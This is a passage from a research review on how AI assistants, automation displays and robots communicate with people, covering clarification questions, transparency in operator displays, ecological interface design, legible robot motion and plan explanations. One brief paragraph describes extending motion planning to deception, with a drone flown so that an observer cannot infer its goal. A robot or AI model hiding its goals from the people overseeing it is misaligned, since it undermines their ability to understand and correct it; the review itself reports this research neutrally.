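AI assistants also rarely ask for clarification in everyday conversations. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label each turn in logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat. They report that assistants were a third as likely as people to ask for clarification, but the people in this comparison were the assistants' own users, who asked in 6% of turns while the assistants asked in 2%. In a third set of conversations, a person played the assistant and also asked in 2% of turns. The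 tasks were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but the clarification figure alone is weak evidence that models ask less than a human assistant would.

Other differences are harder to explain away. Users asked nearly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the AI assistants, but only 1.7 times as many as the human ones. AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. The AI assistants apparently cover several possible meanings at once instead of asking which one the user intended. Users then have to make repairs by rewording or correcting their requests, which they did in about 23% of their turns with an AI and about 7% with a person. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance that a user's next turn would be a repair rose from 12% to 30% if their last turn had been one.

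People may be less willing to make that effort for a machine. According to Abbaschian, Corti and Gillespie found in 2016 that people were less likely to start repairing a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was artificial. The people who gave up questioning GPT-5.2 about baskets seem to fit this finding, but they stopped after their questions had failed, which is a reasonable response to that partner. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, however, people wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. Willingness to repair probably depends both on what people believe about their partner and on whether repairs work.

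### Teaching models to ask

Training may be part of the reason models seldom ask questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write the next turn in conversations between people, such as counselling and language lessons. It was 77.5% less likely than the person to ask a question or acknowledge what the other speaker had said. The researchers then trained a small open model on preferences, teaching it to produce the kind of answer evaluators favour. The longer they trained it, the less its questions and acknowledgements coincided with those of people. Someone comparing two single replies will often prefer the one that gets on with the task, and in the training data 18% of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 14% of the preferred ones.

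It is much easier to make a model ask more questions than to make it ask them at the right moment. When the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, follow-up questions in the counselling conversations rose from 11% of turns to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. The model's questions still often came at different points from the human counsellors' questions.

In a later study, Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,740 real requests, some of which a model can answer well only after asking the user a question. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 scored 23% on average. They behaved correctly on 96% of the requests that needed no question but on only 2% of those that did. The researchers then trained a second model to predict from a request whether the user would run into trouble, and used its predictions to tell a small Llama model when to ask, which raised the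 Llama model's score to 54%. That score is probably inflated, because the researchers had used similar predictions to choose the benchmark's requests, keeping those that the predictor got right with the most confidence. On ordinary conversations, the predictor was only modestly better than chance.

These remedies change only the prompt. Attempts to change the model itself have produced some gains. Poelitz and colleagues cite CollabLLM, a 2025 project by Wu and colleagues, as evidence that models adapted to do more of the grounding collaborate better with people. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained models on examples of people settling on shared names. The trained models shortened their messages by up to 26% in a naming game, according to Zeng and colleagues, and did better at answering questions about documents. They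 had learned to use shorter names, which is different from learning to ask what a name refers to. They also still formed shared names less readily than people do.

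## Simulator experiments on operator displays

Operators of vehicles, aircraft and plants usually watch a display rather than talk with their automation, so the display's designer has to decide in advance what it will show. One approach is to show the automation's reasoning, so that operators can follow how it reached its advice. Another is to show the limits and relationships of the work itself, so that operators can judge advice from any source. Accidents such as those at Three Mile Island and near Strasbourg gave designers reasons to try both. Researchers have since tested these approaches in simulators with students, nuclear crews and ships' navigators.

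### Showing the automation's reasoning

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, is the best-known guide to the first approach. It proposes a three-level model adapted from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which covers what an operator notices around her, what she understands it to mean and what she expects to happen next. At level 1, a display shows what an automated agent is doing and what it proposes. Level 2 adds the agent's reasons, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 adds the agent's predictions and how uncertain they are.

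One of their examples is a planner that helps one operator supervise several uncrewed vehicles. If she wants pictures of a bridge, the planner might propose sending a drone other than the nearest one. With only level 1, she sees a map with the vehicles, their fuel and speed, the goal and the proposed route. She knows what the planner proposes but not why it didn't choose the nearest drone.

Level 2 changes each vehicle's icon, making it larger if the vehicle would arrive sooner and more solid if its equipment suits the job better. The nearest drone's icon is now large because it would arrive first, but faint because it lacks the right camera. A grid of squares shows the fuel in the tank, with a block of colour for each planned task and a line marking the reserve. Any squares below the line that a plan would use turn red.

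At level 3, a timeline shows how long each vehicle will take to finish its tasks, alongside the plan's chance of success. Wide margins around the predicted path mean the drone may not follow it closely. A colour-coded list marks the weather report as old. The operator might now accept the planner's choice of drone but wait for a new forecast before sending it.

Chen and colleagues don't think every operator needs all three levels. In an emergency, the proposed action and its likely result may be enough. They also don't expect transparency to increase trust, since an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less. Trust ratings are therefore a poor test of such a display, which should be judged by whether operators rely on the agent appropriately.

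The symbols on a transparent display can also cause semantic mismatches. In the planner, opacity shows how well a vehicle suits the mission. For a robot that accompanies soldiers, the same report suggests using greater opacity to show uncertainty. An operator who moved from the planner to the robot's display could mistake a solid icon meant as a warning for a recommendation.

### Showing the limits of the work

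Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed the second approach, ecological interface design, around 1990. It is called "ecological" because the designer starts from the operator's working environment rather than the automation. The designer first describes the process at five levels, which form an abstraction hierarchy. The table shows these levels for an invented plant that heats water.

| Level | What it describes | In the hot-water plant |
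|---|---|---|
| **Functional purpose** | What the system is for | Deliver 6 litres a minute at 40°C |
| **Abstract function** | The laws and balances that govern it | Water and heat going in must equal what comes out plus what stays in the tank |
| **Generalized function** | The general processes involved | Supplying, storing and heating water |
| **Physical function** | What the equipment is doing | Pump speed, valve opening, heater power |
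| **Physical form** | Where things are and what they look like | The heater is under the tank, behind a red cover |

The rows above an entry in the table give the reason for it, and the rows below show how the plant achieves it. For example, the heater is there to heat water, which maintains the heat balance needed for the water to leave at 40°C.

A conventional panel mostly shows the fourth level. An ecological display also shows the second, so the operator can see whether the balances hold. If 8 litres a minute flow into a tank and 6 flow out, the tank should gain 2 litres every minute. If the amount in the tank stays the same, 2 litres a minute are going somewhere else. The operator can see the leak even if nobody thought to install an alarm for it. At Three Mile Island, the crew had to piece together a loss of water from scattered instruments.

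The same display lets her check advice. When the plant is running steadily,

heater power = flow × 4.2 × (outlet temperature − inlet temperature)

with power in kilowatts, flow in kilograms per second and temperature in degrees Celsius. Six litres a minute is 0.1 kilograms per second. To heat water from 15°C to 40°C, the heater needs 0.1 × 4.2 × 25 = 10.5 kilowatts. If an automated adviser recommends 8 kilowatts, the display shows that the water will reach only about 34°C. The operator can reject the advice without knowing anything about the software.

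Perhaps the adviser had assumed that the water came in at 21°C. A display of its reasoning would show that assumption, but the operator would have to know or look up the true temperature to see that it was wrong. The ecological display would show that 8 kilowatts is too little, but not why the adviser chose it. It would still show this if the adviser's stated reason were unfaithful, because it doesn't use that reason. A faulty inlet thermometer could mislead the operator on either display.

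Ecological displays are easiest to design for work governed by known laws, such as conservation of mass in a water system. Moderators have no similar law for deciding whether a post is "high-risk".

### Choosing between two vehicles

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, ran one of the more informative tests of the first approach. In it, 131 undergraduates each completed 200 simulated missions, choosing each time between two uninhabited vehicles by comparing how soon each would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of these measures varied between missions, and hazards such as rain could change a vehicle's scores. An automated Recommender recommended one vehicle, and the student had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The Recommender was right 75%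 of the time. The students knew it was fallible, and they learned after each mission whether it had been right.

For half the missions, students saw a display that showed little beyond the weight the Recommender gave to each measure. For the other half, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each measure and bar charts of how it had calculated the scores. Symbols above each bar marked the hazards the Recommender had considered, with the number it had added or subtracted for each. A symbol was missing if the Recommender had overlooked a hazard, and the number was wrong if it had misjudged the hazard's effect. This fuller display therefore showed the Recommender's actual calculation, and an attentive student could find the error. In 10% of the missions with correct advice, the researchers included errors too small to make the advice wrong, so that students couldn't rely on rejecting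 the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

| | Sparse display | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice accepted** | 86% | 91% |
| **Wrong advice rejected** | 72% | 73% |
| **Time for a correct decision** | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| **Workload (1 to 10)** | 4.5 | 4.2 |

By these figures, students made about 82 or 83 correct decisions in 100 missions with the sparse display and 86 or 87 with the fuller one. Almost all the gain came from accepting correct advice more often. Seeing the Recommender's reasoning made hardly any difference to how often students caught its errors.

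Trust and usability ratings also rose, and Tatasciore and colleagues warn that students became more biased towards agreeing with the automation. That sounds worse than it was. They measured bias with the formula

c = −½ [z(A) + z(W)]

where A is the share of right advice accepted, W is the share of wrong advice accepted, and z converts a share into a distance from the centre of a bell curve. A lower c means a stronger tendency to agree. Putting the averages from the table into the formula lowers c from −0.25 to −0.36, although W fell slightly, from 28% to 27%. The students agreed more because they accepted more good advice. In this experiment at least, transparency didn't make them accept more bad advice.

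It is still surprising that the students didn't catch more errors when the display contained the evidence. One possible reason is that an overlooked hazard appeared only as a gap in the chart. A chart with one symbol missing can look complete, so a student had to compare it with the map to notice the gap.

Before the experiment, students completed 20 practice missions without advice, which provide a rough baseline. They chose correctly about 83% of the time, taking about 14 seconds. Compared with this baseline, advice on the sparse display seems to have made them faster but no more accurate. However, their unaided accuracy might have improved with more practice.

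### Why confidence labels did not help

Just over half of the students also saw a label stating whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had told them that these meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. This largely removed the usual ambiguity of words for probability. Even so, students who saw labels did no better overall than those who didn't.

The students did pay attention to the confidence labels. When the Recommender's advice was labeled highly confident, they accepted 91% of its right advice but rejected only 64% of its wrong advice. When it was labeled somewhat confident, the figures were 87% and 74%. The labels made students more or less willing to agree, but students were no better at telling right advice from wrong under one label than under the other. Each label appeared on half of the missions, so the two effects roughly balanced out.

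The Recommender was highly confident in 50 of every 100 missions and wrong in 5 of those 50. A student who accepted all 50 recommendations without looking would have been right 45 times, while the students who saw the labels were right about 44 times. Accepting all 50 would have raised these students' scores slightly, but they would have missed all 5 errors.

Other studies have had mixed results. In McGuirl and Sarter (2006), pilots deciding how to deal with ice on their aircraft followed a system's wrong advice less often when they could see its current confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the system's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so. In Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), *Transparent systems, opaque results*, students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with an adviser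 that was right about 87% of the time. Showing the adviser's confidence had no benefit.

### When people stop checking

Transparency has reduced correct rejection in some experiments. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 study of uncrewed vehicles, with Adella Bhaskara as first author, in which a more transparent display led people to reject less of the wrong advice and made them worse at telling it from right advice. Bhaskara's 2017 review of five early experiments, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, reported that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that adding further information sometimes made it worse. In one of the five, operators' awareness of the situation improved when they saw the agent's reasons and predictions, but not when they also saw its uncertainty.

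People may also ignore an explanation if the system has a good record. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people the same kind of vehicle task with a Recommender that was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. Everyone saw its final scores, and half also saw how it had calculated them. Participants had to judge both whether its information was accurate and whether to accept its advice, so they got no credit for accepting the right vehicle if they misjudged the information.

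People normally reject more good advice from an unreliable system than from a reliable one. Showing the calculations eliminated this difference, but it did not reduce people's tendency to accept more bad advice from the more reliable system. Gegoff and colleagues think that people check a reliable system less. If so, adding an explanation does little to protect operators from the rare errors of a system that is usually right.

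Operators also differ in how much they can take in. In the vehicle study *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), participants with more attention control, the ability to concentrate on relevant information and ignore the rest, used advice more accurately as the display became more transparent. Those with less did not benefit. An average improvement can therefore hide a group of operators whom the display does not help.

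Explaining a system beforehand might avoid crowding the screen. In their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students which factors the ship adviser considered. These students followed its advice more often and steered more safely than participants in an earlier study. But the researchers had also changed the adviser to account for the rules of navigation, so better advice may explain part of the improvement. Feedback on trust seems less promising. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), feedback meant to help people match their trust to a system's performance did not make them more accurate, but a more transparent display did.

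### Three experiments with nuclear crews

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested professional operators rather than students choosing vehicles for course credit. They ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant.

The first two experiments concerned automation that controls individual parts of the plant, such as a controller that adjusts a valve or an interlock that blocks an unsafe action. The transparent displays showed this activity next to the relevant equipment, and the system also gave spoken and visual messages. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports that crews with these displays responded faster to problems, noticed more abnormal readings, completed more of their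 tasks and found the work less demanding. In the second experiment, crews reported better awareness only when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold while the crew monitored it and intervened if necessary. Separate displays showed the agent's current step, any alerts, its upcoming actions and its past actions. Crews without these displays had to infer the agent's progress from the plant's readings. None of the earlier benefits reappeared. Crews with the extra displays were no more aware of the situation and no better at achieving their goals. They also noticed fewer abnormal readings and checked less information.

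Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending transparency to agents. But the third experiment can't show that agents were the problem, because it also changed where the information appeared. Crews in the first two experiments could see what the automation was doing while looking at the equipment, whereas crews in the third had to monitor the plant on one set of displays and the agent on another. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that this may have exceeded what the crews could manage, or that the new displays drew attention away from the plant. Testing the same agent with its activity shown on the plant displays would have given a more informative comparison.

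### What navigators understood

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments that the researchers selected from 1,575 articles published up to January 2021. Eight of the experiments used Chen and colleagues' model. The results depended on what people had to do:

- In six experiments, people responded to the automation's proposals. Transparency generally helped them accept right proposals and reject wrong ones without adding to their workload, though its effect on speed varied.
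- In five, they supervised the automation and could take over. Most found better performance, and the third nuclear experiment was the main exception.
- In six, they only monitored it. The benefits were unclear, partly because there was little performance to measure.

Transparency increased workload in only two of the 17 experiments, which is evidence against the worry that extra information will usually overload people. However, twelve of the experiments used students or other people without relevant expertise, and one had only 10 participants. The review reports no experiment in which transparency made decisions less accurate. This is hard to reconcile with Tatasciore and colleagues' account of Bhaskara's 2021 study, which the review also cites.

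Van de Merwe later worked with navigators to test a system for avoiding collisions at sea. According to his thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, he developed the displays after observing and interviewing 11 navigators, and refined them with five. In van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, 34 navigators interpreted what the system showed them in 16 traffic situations. Half of the testing used busier or more complicated traffic. Four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

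More transparent displays improved the navigators' awareness of the situation without increasing their workload. Complicated traffic normally made it harder for them to understand the system's reasoning, but these displays offset this. The navigators did take longer to understand what the system had decided when the display also showed why.

In the vehicle experiment, by contrast, showing the reasoning saved about a second per decision. The tasks may explain the difference, since the bar charts spared the students arithmetic, while the navigators had more to read before they could answer. The navigators also weren't steering, so their better understanding doesn't establish that they would have avoided more collisions. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024), a related study of ship navigation, found that participants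 preferred displays that helped them predict what would happen. But the extra information did not improve every aspect of awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decisions.

### Why two meta-analyses disagree

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many experiments. According to Pharmer and colleagues, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* that transparency has a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation. But Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, in her doctoral research at the University of Toronto, combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

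The choice of outcome probably explains some of the disagreement. To combine experiments that used different scales, researchers convert each result into an effect size, usually

d = (average with transparency − average without) / standard deviation

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Among students who saw no confidence labels in the vehicle experiment, the effect of transparency was 0.70 on accepting right advice and 0.39 on telling right advice from wrong. On rejecting wrong advice it was only about 0.05, by a rough calculation from the averages. The same experiment can therefore count as strong evidence for transparency or as no evidence, depending on which result goes into the analysis.

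The two analyses also drew on different studies. Sargent and colleagues counted several kinds of information as transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions on how an algorithm works. These can have different effects. Confidence ratings had no effect in two of the experiments above, while an advance explanation may have helped in another.

Finally, the number of studies matters when their results vary. The average effect has a 95% margin of error of roughly

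1.96 × √((T² + E²) / k)

where T is how much the true effect varies between studies, E is the typical sampling error within a study, and k is the number of studies. As an invented example, take an average effect of 0.3 with T = 0.5 and E = 0.2. With ten studies the margin is 0.33, so the true average could be slightly below zero. With forty it is 0.17, and the benefit is clear. Rajabiyazdi's result is therefore compatible with a real average benefit, because failing to establish an improvement is not the same as showing that there is none.

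Her broader conclusion does not depend on the average. A summary of one of her talks, published by TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, reports that different ways of applying transparency had contradictory results even in similar settings. Her own experiment, in which a machine-learning system advised 24 participants on maintenance, found no evidence that presenting a rationale improved reliance. With so few people, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. But if results vary this much, even a large average is a poor guide to whether a particular new display will help, and a designer would have to test that display with both right and wrong advice.

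### How well ecological displays work

The evidence for ecological displays is older, and much of it comes from process control. In 1996, Pawlak and Vicente tested two displays on a simulated plant that pumped and heated water, much like the example above. One showed only the equipment, and the other also showed the balances of water and heat. Operators did equally well with both while the plant ran normally. When something broke, those who could see the balances noticed it sooner and diagnosed it more accurately. The theory predicts this, since the balances matter most when the equipment isn't doing what its controls indicate.

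In a 2002 review, Vicente concluded that ecological displays outperformed existing industrial designs on tasks that required problem solving, but acknowledged that nobody had yet tested them with professionals in a full-scale simulator. Burns and colleagues did so in 2008 with licensed nuclear operators. The ecological displays improved operators' awareness in scenarios that had no written procedure, mainly while they were working out that something was wrong. In scenarios with a procedure, the displays had no clear advantage, and operators did worse with them on some measures.

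Chen and colleagues reported in 2014 that studies had consistently found that ecological displays help people understand and predict automated agents. The nuclear results suggest, more narrowly, that such displays help most when operators face events nobody planned for.

In air traffic control, an ecological display can show all the headings and speeds that would bring an aircraft too close to another, so a controller can see whether a recommended turn is safe and what the alternatives are. Borst and colleagues tested such a display in 2017 with 16 participants, who supervised automated advice that was sometimes based on faulty data. A version that linked the unsafe areas more explicitly to the aircraft causing them helped participants detect and diagnose the faults in complex traffic. But it also seemed to encourage them to take over from the automation whether or not there was a fault,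 perhaps because people who can see several good solutions have less reason to accept the recommended one.

Chen and colleagues describe a 2013 air-traffic study by Bass and colleagues in which a picture of the uncertainty in the traffic information worked better than the automation's probability estimate, even when the estimate came with the logic behind it. This supports showing the state of the work, although adding predicted flight paths gave no significant further benefit. In the air-traffic experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, greater transparency reduced how often aircraft came too close together.

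### Advice that matches the operator's own strategy

A controller may also reject safe advice simply because she would have solved the problem differently. Two aircraft on crossing paths can avoid each other if either one turns, and controllers have their own preferences about which to turn. Researchers use the term "strategic conformance" for the match between a machine's solution and a particular person's way of working. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that it seems to make people accept proposals more often and respond faster.

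Hilburn, Westin and Borst had experienced controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. Later, the controllers saw disguised versions of the same traffic with advice that supposedly came from automation. Some of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often but still rejected some of them.

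In those cases, a difference between the machine's strategy and the person's earlier strategy can't explain the rejection. A controller might have preferred another solution the second time, or been suspicious of anything that came from a machine. Either way, engineers can't ensure acceptance by copying what an operator did before, and an operator's rejection of a solution is weak evidence that it was bad.

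Accepting a machine's advice is also weak evidence that operators follow its reasoning. Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the ship adviser in which participants had learned the standard rule of turning right to pass behind the other ship. They followed the adviser 89% of the time when it recommended turning right, but only 63% when it recommended turning left. The advice to turn left was usually justified, and participants who turned right anyway passed much closer to the other ship.

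## Robots and planners that adapt to what people expect

Some robotics researchers give the machine a model of the person watching it, because a display that shows every operator the same information can't allow for what a particular operator expects. If she expects the machine to turn right, for example, it can either turn right or correct her expectation.

### Motion that reveals its goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two properties that engineers had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer expects once she knows the goal, and legible if it lets her work out the goal early. Roboticists use "legible" more narrowly than most people do, to describe only what a movement reveals about its purpose.

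If a robot's hand reaches straight for one of two bottles standing close together, it moves as people expect, but for most of the reach they can't tell which bottle is the target. If the hand first bends away from the other bottle, people can identify the target sooner, but the path is not the one they expect.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that the observer expects efficient movement, so she favours whichever goal the path so far would serve best:

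P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C − V_G(now)) / exp(−V_G(start))

P(G) is how likely she thought goal G was beforehand, and C is the cost of the path so far, for example its length. V_G is the cost of the best route to G, either from the robot's current position or from the start. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal G*, with early moments counting more:

legibility = Σ P(G* | path up to t) × (T − t) / Σ (T − t)

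where T is the duration of the whole movement. (The original uses integrals.)

As an invented example, the inspection drone flies to one of two cranes on a ship's deck. The cranes are 20 metres apart, and the drone starts 40 metres back from the point midway between them. Suppose that every 10 metres of flight adds 1 to the cost. The cranes are equally far from the start and equally likely, so most of the formula cancels:

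P(right crane) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/10))

where d is how many metres closer the drone is to the right crane than to the left one. The flight takes four time steps, which makes the weights 3, 2 and 1 after the first three. One path goes straight to the right crane. The other swings 5 metres beyond it to the right and then comes back.

| | Straight path | Path that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability after step 1 (weight 3)** | 53.9% | 64.7% |
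| **Probability after step 2 (weight 2)** | 60.8% | 75.8% |
| **Probability after step 3 (weight 1)** | 72.8% | 82.8% |
| **Legibility score** | 59.4% | 71.4% |
| **Length** | 41.2 m | 46.5 m |

The second path is 13% longer, and in return the observer can be fairly sure of the goal halfway through the flight.

The score never penalizes a detour, because the cost of the path so far is the same whichever crane the drone is heading for and cancels out of the formula. If the drone flew far out to the right and stayed there, the calculated probability would approach 88%, although anyone watching would long since have decided that it was going somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that a planner maximizing the score can stray arbitrarily far from the expected path, so they limit the path's cost.

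Exaggeration doesn't suit every scene either. If a third crane stands between the other two, the most legible route to it is straight, because any swerve suggests one of its neighbours. Near an obstacle, the planner may steer closer to it than people expect to make the goal clear.

### How observers read the movements

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reached for one of two objects. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earned more points for earlier correct answers.

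In the guessing task, people scored an average of 6.75 with legible paths and 5.73 with predictable paths, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. On a seven-point scale, they rated predictable paths 0.8 points higher than legible ones for matching their expectations. Both effects were small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation in people's responses.

HERB was an exception because its "predictable" path matched expectations no better than its legible one. The researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, and each gave a different answer. One thought it would move one joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the second object as a prop. A robot that assumes all observers share one standard idea of efficiency will therefore be wrong about what many of them expect, at least until they get used to the robot.

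A second experiment, with 297 usable participants, tested seven increasingly exaggerated paths for the dot. Moderate exaggeration helped people guess the goal, but going further didn't help more. Performance didn't fall significantly at the extreme, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less sure of the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

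Working beside a robot is much harder than watching videos of one. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance and made people more comfortable in a shared physical task. According to *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020), one collaboration study found that legible motion made the work more fluid than predictable motion did.

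*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses the score with the same weights. Newer work has changed how robots generate the motion and what the motion reveals. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticizes a recent method for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is, which matters because a detour is unnecessary when only one goal is plausible. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with robots that a person partly steers. Such a robot has no goal of its own, so its movement has to show which goal it has inferred for the user. The share of control it takes indicates how confident it is in that inference.

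Engineers can also use a model of the observer to hide a goal. Dragan's thesis extends the method to deception. In the crane example, a planner that kept the probability near 50% for as long as possible would fly the drone up the middle.

### Following the person's map or correcting it

An observer's expectations about a whole plan, rather than a single movement, depend on what she knows about the place and the machine. Suppose a commander outside a damaged building sends a robot to a storeroom. Her map predates the damage, while the robot's map includes rubble that slows it on two of the three routes.

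| Route | Minutes on her map | Minutes on the robot's map | Corrections that make it look best to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main corridor** | 4 | 16 | None |
| **Kitchen** | 6 | 11 | One: rubble in the corridor |
| **Loading bay** | 9 | 9 | Two: rubble in the corridor and the kitchen |

The robot's best route is through the loading bay. This will puzzle the commander, because her map shows quicker routes through the main corridor and the kitchen but doesn't show the rubble on each. In explicable planning, the robot chooses a plan that makes sense in the person's model, so it takes the main corridor without explanation and arrives seven minutes later than it could have. In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its own best plan and gives her the fewest corrections to her model that would make that plan look best to her. It has to mention both patches of rubble, because if it mentioned only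 one, she would still prefer the other route. It can leave out a collapsed staircase in another wing. The robot can also combine the two approaches by telling her about the rubble in the main corridor and going through the kitchen, which delays it by two minutes.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, set this out formally. Let π be the best plan in the robot's model and M_H the person's model. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns M_H into a new model M′. It is complete if

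cost of π in M′ = cost of the best plan in M′

The researchers search for the smallest complete set of corrections. Each correction has to agree with the robot's own model, so the robot can't justify its route by reporting rubble that isn't in that model. But if the robot's map is wrong, its corrections will lead the commander to the same mistake.

The smallest explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. In the paper's main example, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. The person doesn't know about either requirement, or that tucking the arm automatically makes the robot crouch. Telling her that the arm must be tucked before moving is enough to explain the plan. But if she then learned that the robot must also crouch, and not that tucking takes care of it, the same plan would look impossible to her. Some explanations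 hold up under any later correction, but they generally have to include more.

Explicable planning takes extra time and doesn't correct the person's mistake. After watching the robot take the main corridor, the commander may still think the corridor is clear and send a rescue team down it. The robot's behaviour matches her expectation, much as the drone's behaviour matched what its operator meant by "hold" until the tide turned.

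### How people judged the explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested these ideas in a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* (2018). In the first experiment, 22 students played the robot and explained 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Twelve students had only to show that each route was correct and the best available, and mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and mostly produced the smallest complete explanation. This supports the theory only modestly, because the second group's instructions nearly described the answer. Students were more convinced that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added notes, and some compared the route's cost with that of a particular alternative.

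In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation. People who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged correctly. However, when the explanation was complete, the correct answer was always "best", so someone who took any explanation as a sign that the route was best would have done just as well. Better evidence comes from maps where the robot gave only the corrections that concerned its own route. These showed that the route would work but not that it was the best, and participants usually noticed the difference.

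Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But every route in the experiment was workable, so the results can't show whether such explanations help people reject a faulty plan.

The costs followed the same pattern as in the storeroom example. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction, and explicable plans cost 16 and needed none. People asked for an explanation of the explicable plans about a third of the time, even though these were the best plans available on their own maps. The researchers attributed this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the difficulty of finding the best route by eye. The theory assumes that a person with the right map will see which plan is best, but she may still have a lot to work out even after a short explanation.

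*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can tie for the smallest, and that people value them differently even when they are formally equivalent. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes how a robot that doesn't know what a person believes can give an explanation that works for several possible models of her. This means telling some people things they already know. The same work questions whether explanations need optimal plans, since for some systems that combine continuous and discrete changes, no algorithm can always find one.

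### Language models as models of the observer

These methods need a description of what the person believes, and few users would write one. Researchers have tried two ways of getting one from a language model.

A more ambitious approach is to have the language model stand in for the observer. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 how a person would see a robot's behaviour in 20 situations, such as whether the person would find the Fetch robot's tucking and crouching explicable. The models did very well on plain descriptions but failed when irrelevant or inconsistent details were added. One added detail was a label on the robot reading "Not a Legible robot", in print too small for the observer to read. Both models are several generations old, so the failures are weak evidence about current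 ones. They still show that a good score on plain descriptions isn't enough, since real rooms are full of irrelevant details.

The second way requires less of the language model, which only has to find the fact on which the person and the robot differ. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When the user asks a question such as "Why can you not grasp the apple?", the language model picks out the object and the action. It then checks whether the robot has information about that kind of object, whether the action is in fact available, whether the robot has located the object, and whether an unmet condition is blocking the action. The system bases its explanation on the first check that accounts for the disagreement.

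The user can also correct the robot. If it reports that the microwave is closed, she can reply "But the microwave is open!" and the software changes its record. This helps when the robot's sensors are at fault, but a mistaken user can make a correct record wrong.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 situations, running each three times. It explained missing objects correctly every time, but unmet conditions only 79% of the time. Some errors were semantic mismatches inside the system. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took to be an Ikea bag. Giving the model a dictionary of unusual names raised the figure to 92%, though this test used only 11 situations. One of the researchers and the language model that had written the explanations both graded them, and their grades agreed closely. The researchers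 do not yet know whether the explanations help users.

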